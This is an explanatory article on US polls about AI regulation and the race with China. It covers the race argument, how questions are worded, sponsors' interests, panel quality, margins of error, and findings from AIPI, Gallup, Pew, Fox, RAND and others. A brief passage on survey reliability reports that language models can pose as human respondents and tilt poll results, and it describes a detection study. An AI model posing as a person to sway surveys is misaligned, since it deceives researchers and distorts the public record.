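# US opinion polls on AI regulation and competition with China

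## The race argument, the pollsters and how to read their questions

American politicians disagree about how strictly to regulate artificial intelligence, and they often cite China in the dispute. Some want companies to test powerful AI models for dangers before release, or want states to write their own AI rules. Others warn that such rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Some of these critics favor preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing AI rules. Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public about both concerns. Most polls that make people choose between safety rules and speed find more support for the rules. Other polls find that Americans also want their country to lead in AI, and advocates on each side cite the findings that help them.

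### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that regulating AI slows American developers and so lets China take the lead. As a case against regulation it needs three premises:

1. Rules on AI slow American developers.
2. If American developers slow down, China takes the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

People can reject the argument at any of these points. One person may think that a safety test delays a company by a few weeks at most. Another may doubt that China has enough advanced chips to benefit from the delay, and a third may accept the whole forecast and still prefer the tests.

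The race argument is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that if the country restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument from there. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House AI adviser David Sacks praised President Trump for rescinding an order by President Biden that, Sacks said, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means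 Falling Behind China)*, adds Trump and Senator Ted Cruz to those who have made the argument.

People can believe that the United States is in an AI race with China without accepting the argument that it must loosen regulation to win. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of the danger if China builds powerful AI first, and has concluded that the United States needs tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling technology such as AI chips abroad. These controls hold China back without loosening any safety rule at home. So when a voter tells a pollster that America must stay ahead, that answer doesn't show whether the voter supports regulation.

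A poll can show whether the public accepts the race argument. It cannot show whether the argument is true. Transformer's article disputes the picture of China behind it, pointing out that the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, makes no mention of human-level or superhuman AI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Nor can a poll show whether the people who make the argument mean it. Transformer allows that some do, and suspects others of wanting government contracts or looser rules. (Its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with a focus on global catastrophic risk, so it has a position in this debate too.)

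### Three kinds of question

The simplest kind of question asks people to rate a single goal. An invented example is "How important is it to you that the United States has the most advanced AI in the world?" The same person can answer "very important" to this and to a similar question about safety, without having to choose between them. Ratings show what people value, but not how much of one goal they would give up for another.

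A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goods: "Should the government require safety tests for AI, even if China catches up, or drop the tests so that American companies stay ahead?" This is harder to answer and more informative, but the wording assumes the first two premises of the race argument. Respondents who think the tests would slow nobody down cannot say so, and may choose the tests because they see no trade-off. A majority for rules can therefore include both people who would accept a Chinese lead and people who do not expect one.

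The trade-off a question presents also matters. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, the stated drawback of keeping rules was slower development, with no mention of China. Change Research included the lead over China in its question, so only its wording put the race argument itself to voters. Some answers are also bundled options, which join two or more ideas. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute offered voters one answer that combined keeping powerful AI from America's enemies with maintaining America's strategic advantage, so it is impossible to tell which half attracted the people who chose it.

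A persuasion test measures whether an argument changes minds. The pollster splits the sample in half at random. One half reads, say, "Some experts warn that AI rules would let China overtake the United States," and then answers "Do you support or oppose required safety tests?" The other half answers the same question without reading the warning. Because the split is random, the difference between the two halves' answers estimates the warning's effect.

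Many polls attach arguments to a question without running this test. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wordings and percentages from the institute's June poll. One question, on shared international safety standards, includes an argument for them and an argument against them, which is that China would carry on without restrictions. Such a question measures support among people who have just read both arguments. It cannot show how much either argument changed people's answers unless a comparable group answers without seeing the arguments.

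### Who pays, and who answers

Sponsors choose the topics and usually approve the wording, so it helps to know what they want. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes itself as an independent research organization, but Slingshot, the publicity firm that handled its launch, presents it in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* as a think tank "seeking to promote responsible AI regulations that mitigate catastrophic risk". AIPI's founder, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies. AIPI advocates a cautious path and tends to ask about one in its polls.

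The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Gallup's partner, began with a different concern. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched it in October 2021 to recommend ways to strengthen "America's long-term global competitiveness" in AI and other technologies (SCSP, 2021). The partnership has continued, and Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) is based on their joint survey of 3,152 adults that June. A sponsor's interest does not make a finding wrong, but findings that go against that interest are somewhat more credible.

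Pollsters also differ in how they find people. Opt-in panels are made up of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for small rewards. Gallup explains that companies recruit for these panels through online advertisements and consumer lists, and that most let people sign up without an invitation. The panels are cheap, quick and large, but nobody knows how likely a given American was to end up in one. For a probability-based panel, researchers select at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. Gallup recruits its own panel through random phone numbers or addresses. The Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes sending letters to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file, and AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes using telephone calls and home visits as well as mail.

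The polls also cover different populations. AIPI polls likely voters. Fox News (2026) and Change Research report on registered voters, YouGov (2026) on adult citizens, and Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC on all adults. RAND, a research institute, also polls on AI. So do two sponsors with a stake in the outcome: TechNet, which represents technology companies, and America's New Majority Project, which has ties to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House.

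| Pollster or sponsor | Who stands behind it | How it finds respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Think tank that favors AI safety rules | Opt-in web panels |
| Gallup with SCSP | Polling company; Schmidt's competitiveness group | Probability-based panel |
| Pew Research Center | Research center that takes no policy positions; The Pew Charitable Trusts is its main funder | Probability-based panel |
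| YouGov | Commercial pollster, also works for CBS News | Opt-in panel |
| AP-NORC | The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago | Probability-based panel |
| RAND | Nonprofit research institute | Its own probability-based panel, the American Life Panel |
| Fox News | Broadcaster; a Democratic and a Republican firm run the poll | Random draws from a voter file |
| Change Research | Commercial pollster with many Democratic clients | Online recruitment, mainly opt-in |
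| TechNet | Technology industry association | Depends on the firm it hires |
| America's New Majority Project | Gingrich-linked political group | Depends on the firm it hires |

Opt-in panels have a fraud problem. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents for Pew. Of these, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one trap. Bogus respondents tend to say "yes" to anything. Before screening, 7% of the sample answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, and after Mercer removed the people who had failed a trap, 1% did. In an AI poll, this habit most distorts agree-or-disagree and support-or-oppose questions, because every careless "yes" counts as support for whatever rule the pollster describes. A forced choice between two policies is safer if the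 pollster randomizes the order of the options.

The sample in that study came from a marketplace run by the survey company Cint, according to Pew Research Center. Cint also supplied AIPI's June respondents. The 18% rate of fake respondents may not hold for AIPI's sample, because Pew set no demographic quotas and AIPI gives less weight to people who fail its attention checks. Still, outsiders have little information for judging such samples. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer 2026) found that marketplaces such as Cint list hundreds of panels with no visible details of how they were built or are managed.

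AI may make polls even less reliable. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth showed that language models can pass as human respondents and tilt a poll's results (Euronews, 2025). It is unclear how often this happens. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1% of responses at twelve companies and about 16% at a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detector.

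Random selection also has problems. Pew's June 2026 survey had an overall response rate of 3%, although 86% of the panelists invited to take it did so. The 3% is the product of that figure and three others: 12% of people had responded to the original recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those were still active. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the few who remain are unlikely to resemble everyone else. They point to the 2020 election, when all 81 probability-based samples in one comparison overstated Joe Biden's vote share. Enns and Marshall both work for Verasight, which sells probability-based and nonprobability samples. In their evidence from 2024, probability-based polls did slightly better overall but slightly worse among the more transparent pollsters. Gallup maintains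 that research consistently finds probability-based samples more accurate.

The dispute over opt-in samples matters more for some findings than for others. Pew doesn't use them, yet Pew Research Center's *Q&A* says they may match probability-based samples on the opinions of all adults but go wrong on young adults and rare behaviors. If a national poll splits three to one on AI rules, the question wording is more likely to have distorted the result than the panel is. For a claim about voters under 30, an opt-in panel could also be a serious source of error.

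### What a margin of error omits

The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally publish that figure. For 1,007 people, the size of AIPI's June 2026 sample, the formula gives ±3.1 percentage points.

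The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports ±4.2 instead, probably because of weighting. If a sample has too few people without degrees, for example, the pollster gives each of their answers more weight. This corrects the balance but makes the result depend more on fewer people. Solving the formula for *n* with a margin of 4.2 points gives roughly 545, so after weighting, the 1,007 interviews are about as precise as 545 from a simple random sample. Statisticians call the ratio of the two numbers, here about 1.85, the design effect. That is not alarmingly high, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults.

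This loss of precision matters more for small groups. AIPI's sample included about 339 Republicans. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of ±5.3 points, and the same design effect raises it to about ±7. Comparing them with a similar number of Democrats adds the uncertainty of both groups, so the margin on the gap between the parties is about ±10 points when opinion is evenly divided and about ±8 when some 80% of each party give the same answer. AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible" because the gaps on its main safety items were two to six points. Gaps that small could be noise, but they don't prove that the parties agree, since a measured gap of five points is compatible with a true gap of thirteen. Larger samples have smaller margins. AP-NORC (2026) reports ±4.6 points for 878 Republicans, and Pew Research Center reports ±2.8 for 1,513 Republicans and people who lean Republican.

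These calculations cover only error due to chance, not error from loaded wording, fake respondents or the missing views of people who never answer. For opt-in samples, even the estimate of chance error is shaky, because the formula assumes respondents were selected at random and they weren't. Langer quotes AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, which calls a sampling margin for such samples "misleading". AIPI's margin of ±4.2 is better read as a minimum.

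How much larger the true error is depends on the poll. Election polls can be checked against the vote, and in those from 1998 to 2014 the total error was about twice what the reported margins implied. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) discusses that finding and cautions against applying it to every survey. On questions that government statistics also cover, Pew Research Center found its own polling off by an average of four points. Opinions about AI rules have no such benchmark. The nearest substitute is to compare polls with different sponsors, panels and wordings and look for results that hold across them.

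## The case that voters put safety rules ahead of racing China

Supporters of AI rules can cite polls from 2023 to 2026 by a safety group, a competitiveness group, Fox News and a Republican polling firm, all of which asked Americans to choose between safety and speed. In each poll, the safer option won by more than two to one, and more Republicans chose it than rejected it. However, many of the questions don't mention China, so the case that voters put safety ahead of racing China depends heavily on the few that do.

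### The AI Policy Institute's polls

AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 with a poll of 1,001 voters, which YouGov had conducted online from July 18 to 21. Two figures for slowing AI down still circulate from it, 72% and 82%. They answer different questions, as AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) shows in a list that the research project kept updating until 2024:

- After reading brief arguments, 82% said "we should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% said "we should speed up development".
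- Asked about slowing down "the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", 72% were in favor, while 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly.

The 82% statement is easier to agree with, since a voter who is happy with the present pace can still favor going "slowly and deliberately". The AI Policy Institute's launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, mistakenly compares the 72% with "just 8%" who wanted to speed up, but the 8% comes from the other question. The correct figure is 12%, which reduces the ratio from 9:1 to 6:1. The same poll has a second 82% result, for agreement that people can't trust tech executives to regulate their own industry.

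Neither pair of answers mentions China or includes a middle option. When the polling firm Public First offered 2,052 people a middle option in March 2023, 33% wanted to slow AI down, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace, and 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts. The 2023 polls therefore show that few people wanted AI to go faster, but they don't show that a settled majority wanted it to go slower.

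In late June 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two approaches to AI. One was "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant blocking the release of any AI tool that could help terrorists or hostile countries attack the United States. The other was moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach won the support of 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. AIPI gave the results to TIME, which reported a margin of error of 3.4 points.

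AIPI also asked how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half of voters wanted to use it to stop every country, including their own, from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The remaining quarter or so chose neither.

These answers are good evidence that voters dislike an all-out race, but weaker evidence that they would accept second place. Both cautious options also promise security, so respondents could choose them without giving anything up to China. The careful approach keeps dangerous tools away from adversaries, and the plan to stop every country assumes that the United States is ahead and can hold the others back.

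The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports an online poll of 1,228 people, conducted from January 19 to 21, 2025. Asked directly about regulation, respondents preferred "safety mandates" to "no regulation" by 73% to 7%, with 74% support in each party. Under the mandates, a company could release an advanced model only after a government board certified that it had accounted for extreme risks, such as the model's use in making bioweapons. Another question, about how to keep the lead, mentioned China but didn't require respondents to trade the lead for safety.

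A year later, AIPI put a similar choice to 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% favored guardrails in both polls, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states favored no regulation.

In the national poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, mandatory standards won by 78% to 8%, with 14% not sure. The five-point rise since January 2025 may not reflect a change in opinion, because the AI Policy Institute had changed the policy it asked about. *AI Crosstabs* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the new wording, which leaves out the government board and adds protection against AI "evading human control". Voters may have preferred a lighter requirement aimed at a more frightening risk. The difference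 is also small enough to be due to chance.

The 78% question doesn't mention China. Elsewhere in the poll, AIPI told respondents that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about releasing advanced models without review. Asked which the government should focus on, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose helping companies develop AI quickly. Among 2024 Trump voters, the split was 60% to 24%.

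China did appear in the argument against shared international safety standards, and support for those standards was lower, at 55% to 26% overall and 49% to 33% among Republicans. Some of that drop may reflect dislike of international agreements, since the argument also included a warning about foreign governments gaining influence over American companies.

### Polls with other sponsors

The 2025 Gallup survey is harder to dismiss as advocacy, because its partner, SCSP, exists to promote American competitiveness. Vigers and Lall reported that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

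In the same survey 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If every respondent answered both questions, the two groups must overlap by at least

80 + 79 − 100 = 59 percentage points.

So at least 59% of adults wanted the United States to lead in AI and still chose safety rules. Confidence in the country's lead does not explain that choice. About 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and more people thought the country was falling behind (22%) than moving ahead (12%). Only 14% wanted the United States to develop AI on its own, while 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries and 19% with a few close allies.

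The word "maintain" in Gallup's question favors the pro-rules answer, though, because people who assume that sensible protections already exist may want to keep them without wanting more. Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind. Other answers suggest that nearly everyone supports some kind of oversight but that people disagree about who should provide it. While 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, only 54% said the government should write rules for private companies, and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared ones. For safety tests before release, 72% wanted independent experts to run them and 48% wanted the government to.

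In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to AI development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Of the polls with published figures, this one shows the clearest majority against racing China. Its sample is also one of the better ones, because the pollsters drew names at random from a voter file and interviewed most people by phone.

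A "careful approach" does not necessarily mean regulation. When the same voters said who should oversee AI, 28% picked the tech industry and about one in ten wanted no regulation. A Fox poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 asked about regulation more directly. In that poll, 80% of voters, including 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats, said rules should put protecting the public first, while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Balara's report of the May result doesn't mention China.

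The age pattern reversed between the two Fox polls. In December, when the question linked speed to staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want caution. In May, when the alternative to protecting the public was innovation, 88% of voters over 65 put protection first, compared with 66% of those under 30. Older voters may be more cautious about AI in general but also more worried about China, which would fit Pew Research Center's finding that they care more about American leadership in AI. This explanation is only a guess because the subgroups are so small.

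Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, based on a poll of 2,299 registered voters on March 23–28, 2025, comes closest to testing the full race argument. It reports that 62% wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair, "even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. In the same survey, 65% thought it worthwhile to try to preserve the US lead over China, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

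In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead in AI. Swartz reports that a majority chose the rules, but gives no percentage and directs readers to a data portal for the full results. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but Swartz calls their support a majority only for 2025, so it may have been below half in 2026. The missing percentages matter because the question states the tradeoff so directly.

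A more recent poll asked voters about a similar choice, though only in two states. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio on October 19–22, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reports that 67% in each state wanted reasonable AI safety measures even if the country was not always first in the global AI race, while 24% in Iowa and 26% in Ohio wanted to put innovation first with fewer rules. Republicans also chose safety, by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. The wording favors the safety option, since few people oppose "reasonable" measures and being "not always first" is only a minor loss. Inquire did not disclose in its memo who paid for the poll.

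The table orders these questions roughly by how close they come to the race argument. It leaves out the April 2026 Change Research poll, which has no published percentages.

| Poll | What the alternative offered | Safety | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | No regulation | 73% | 7% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Gallup 2025, in Vigers and Lall | The fastest possible development | 80% | 9% |
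| Fox News May 2026, in Balara | Innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Innovation and competitiveness | 62% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Helping companies develop AI quickly, after a mention of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Inquire October 2026, in Stanciuc | Innovation first, with fewer rules | 67% in both states | 24% in Iowa, 26% in Ohio |
| AIPI June 2024, in TIME | Outpacing China | 50% | 23% |
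| Fox News December 2025, in Balara | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |

The right-hand column is more useful for comparison, because the safety share depends heavily on how many people say they aren't sure. Fewer than one in ten respondents choose deregulation or speed for its own sake. The share rises to between a fifth and a quarter when the question mentions innovation or a lead over other countries. The pollsters used different samples and asked about different policies, so this pattern doesn't measure the effect of the wording. AIPI's 2023 poll is an exception, since only 8% wanted to speed up after reading brief arguments. Still, if the race argument had persuaded most Americans, the bottom rows should look very different.

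Politico's September 2026 poll is less favorable to the case. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value staying ahead. This question was about slowing down, whereas most of the other polls' questions were about rules or being careful. People who expect rules to have few drawbacks may readily support them but hesitate when a pollster mentions delay.

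### Pace and regulation without China

Several large polls ask whether AI is moving too fast or whether the government is doing enough. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, and 2% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that offered a "right pace" option. In that poll, 64% said too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter about right. The parties differed more on this question than on most safety questions, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying too quickly.

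The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% of Americans thought it had done too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less.

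Respondents to these questions didn't have to choose between rules and a lead over China, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still want the United States to move faster than China. But the answers do show that support for regulation doesn't depend on a sponsor's careful wording of a trade-off, since support is nearly as high when pollsters don't mention dangers or name anyone to blame.

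### How advocates use the results

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says the central questions in its June 2026 poll "presented regulation with the counterargument attached" and that voters chose mandatory standards anyway. But the 78% question included no counterargument. Its standards option mentions bioweapons and loss of human control, while its no-regulation option doesn't mention innovation benefits or a rival country. AIPI did attach arguments to other questions, where support was mostly lower. Those results are better evidence for its claim. For example, respondents favored required safety tests before release by 71% to 13% after reading that opponents feared slower innovation.

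The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also overstates Republican support, claiming in a report heading that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. In its own crosstabs, smaller majorities of Republicans preferred required government review to voluntary review (62%) and government-led standards to company-led ones (61%), while 49% supported shared international standards.

Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, drew a broader conclusion from the 2024 results, telling TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", that voters also consider it risky to give industry free rein, and that they overwhelmingly want a "third way" of development with guardrails. Voters do choose that option when AIPI offers it. In June 2026, guardrails beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and also beat no regulation.

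But many voters were open to a halt. In AIPI's 2023 poll, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. In June 2026, voters preferred the temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Colson is right that guardrails are the most popular of the three policies, but many voters also seem to prefer a halt to an unregulated race, which is a stronger rejection of racing than the "third way" implies.

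Other groups reuse these figures, sometimes years later. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, repeats the 2023 findings that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 82% distrusted tech executives, and matches both numbers to the right questions. TIME was less precise when it reported that 82% preferred "slowing down AI development", since those voters had chosen to go slowly and deliberately. Politicians cannot tell from these 2023 figures how voters would respond to a warning about China.

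Advocates also tell politicians that the issue can win votes. Stanciuc reports that Inquire's memo says candidates who oppose safety measures "risk political backlash", and more than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supports such measures. But respondents give up nothing by saying so in a poll about AI. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) noted that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. Concern has grown since then, but Navigator Research found in October 2026 that Americans ranked AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress.

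## The case that voters want the US to stay ahead of China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and more of them think China is ahead than think the United States is. Politicians who oppose strict AI rules can therefore say they are voicing a real public concern. They can add that people find it harder to support safety rules when a poll question mentions that the rules could let China take the lead. There is good evidence that Americans value the lead, but less that they would give up safety rules to keep it. Some 2026 polls show the public divided on that choice.

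### How much Americans value the lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports the survey most favorable to this case. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Some 72% chose 6 or more, and 37% chose 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was about as high, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10.

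RAND asked whether the public sees AI as a "must-win domain of strategic competition" and answered with "a resounding yes". The figures support a weaker conclusion. About 15% of respondents chose 6 or 7, and someone who rates a goal 6 out of 10 may not want to sacrifice much for it. Neither survey question mentioned a trade-off.

RAND also asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China. If fear of China were the main reason for wanting to lead, worry should have risen with familiarity too. RAND infers that many Americans want the lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about China reflects a wider rivalry. That is plausible, but RAND didn't ask people for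 their reasons, and those familiar with AI may differ in other ways, such as being more likely to work in technology. Worry about China also doesn't always determine what people do. RAND notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google app stores after its release in January 2025.

Americans sounded less eager when the answer choices were words instead of numbers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted June 22–28, 2026. It found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The toplines (Pew Research Center, 2026) split the 43% into 22% "extremely" and 21% "very". Adding the "somewhat" answers brings the total to 77%,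 close to RAND's 72% and to the 79% who told Gallup in 2025 that having more advanced AI than other countries was important.

Among people 65 and over, 56% called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the younger group, 36% said it was not too or not at all important. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so voters probably care somewhat more about the lead than adults in general do.

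Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

| Group in Pew's June 2026 survey | US leadership extremely or very important | China is ahead | US is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 36% | 12% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 43% | 9% |
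| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 41% | 7% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans, and women more likely than men, to think China was ahead, but both groups were less likely to consider American leadership important. So believing that the US has fallen behind does not seem to be what makes people want it to lead, although these are group averages and individuals may differ. Republicans have also heard their own president say that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", a line Pew Research Center quotes.

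Support for winning was lower in a survey that let respondents reject the idea of a race. *Disfavored Nation* (2026) is by American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China. YouGov interviewed 1,000 people for it in early May 2026. Winning the AI race was very important to 32% and somewhat important to 18%, while 10% said it was not important and 15% weren't sure. (The summary gives the total for "very" and "somewhat" as 54%, but the main text and the chart both give 50%.) The remaining 25% chose the answer that AI is not a race and that "everyone benefits from technological progress". This answer combines two claims, and some people may have picked it for the optimistic second one.

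The partisan gap was wide here too, with 49% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats calling the race very important. Only 31% of Generation Z considered winning at least somewhat important, but that group had 122 respondents, so the margin of error is about ±9 points even before weighting. Baby boomers were also more worried than Generation Z about all six listed dangers from Chinese AI, including hacking, surveillance and military use.

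The same respondents agreed more about chips. After reading arguments on both sides, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales of AI chips to China, including half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans. This is some of the best evidence that voters want to keep China behind, though it doesn't show that they oppose safety rules, since a chip ban wouldn't change those rules.

### Where competing with China ranks

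In its September 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked how important competing with China and other goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

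Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to consider innovation highly important, but Republicans placed more importance on competing with other countries. A politician who wants Democrats to support faster AI development may therefore do better to talk about innovation than about China.

Competing with China came last among these goals, but respondents rated each goal separately rather than ranking them. The order is based on the share who chose one of the top two answers. Someone who calls human control "extremely important" and competing with China "somewhat important" counts toward the first figure but not the second, even though they want both. If many people answer that way, a goal can have wide support and still come last. The cutoff makes a large difference in Pew's question, where support for leadership is 43% without the "somewhat" answers and 77% with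 them. AP-NORC also asked specifically about the government, and some people may want American companies to beat Chinese ones without thinking that is the government's job.

China's low ranking suggests that most people care less about competing with it than about keeping AI under human control, which is a problem for anyone who wants to loosen controls to compete. It doesn't mean that people are indifferent to China. But some voters reject the argument that the US must do something because China is doing it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't accept the attitude "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

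### Polls that name a Chinese lead as the cost

The race argument does better when a question states it and makes the opposing answer less attractive. In March 2026, Napolitan News (2026), Scott Rasmussen's polling outlet, asked Americans whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited government regulation or to impose strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI. Limited regulation was the bigger risk to 43% and strict regulation to 33%, while about a quarter chose neither.

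This result is much closer than those in the polls that advocates of safety rules prefer, probably because Napolitan News compared "limited" with "strict" regulation, whereas the AI Policy Institute compared safety mandates with no regulation. Few people want no rules, but many may be content with light ones. However, Napolitan News asked respondents which risk was bigger, not which policy they wanted. A respondent could fear a Chinese lead more and still favor strict rules because they thought that lead was unlikely.

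Politico's September 2026 poll found the public similarly divided over slowing down. Polling by the Gingrich-linked America's New Majority Project also found that considering the threat from China weakened support for limits on AI, but only a minority still preferred rapid development. None of these three polls found a majority in favor of speed. A Republican politician may not need majority support, since Trump's voters were especially likely to value staying ahead in Politico's poll. Fortune reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

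### How opponents of strict rules use polls

TechNet, a technology industry association, wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24, 2025. Several questions connected AI policy to foreign competition.

| What TechNet asked | Concerned, or agree | Not concerned, or disagree |
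|---|---|---|
| How concerning is it that "adversaries of the United States, like China, could be winning the race" in AI? | 69% | 20% |
| How concerned are you that "other countries are moving faster than the United States" in AI, "potentially threatening America's long term security and global leadership"? | 69% | 19% |
| After a reminder that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills: how concerned are you that "this fragmented system of AI laws will make it more difficult" for the country "to beat adversaries like China in AI development"? | 67% | 19% |
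| Do you agree that "fragmented state regulations around AI" would weaken the country's "ability to compete with foreign nations and undermine American global AI leadership"? | 62% | 18% |

The last two questions, which bring state laws into the race argument, are weaker support for preemption than they appear to be. The word "fragmented" makes the state laws sound disorderly, and neither question gives a reason for having them. Concern was also moderate, with 26% very concerned and 41% somewhat concerned on the question about beating China. Most importantly, the complaint is that the laws differ, not that they are too strict, so a voter who shares it could be just as happy with a demanding federal law as with a lenient one.

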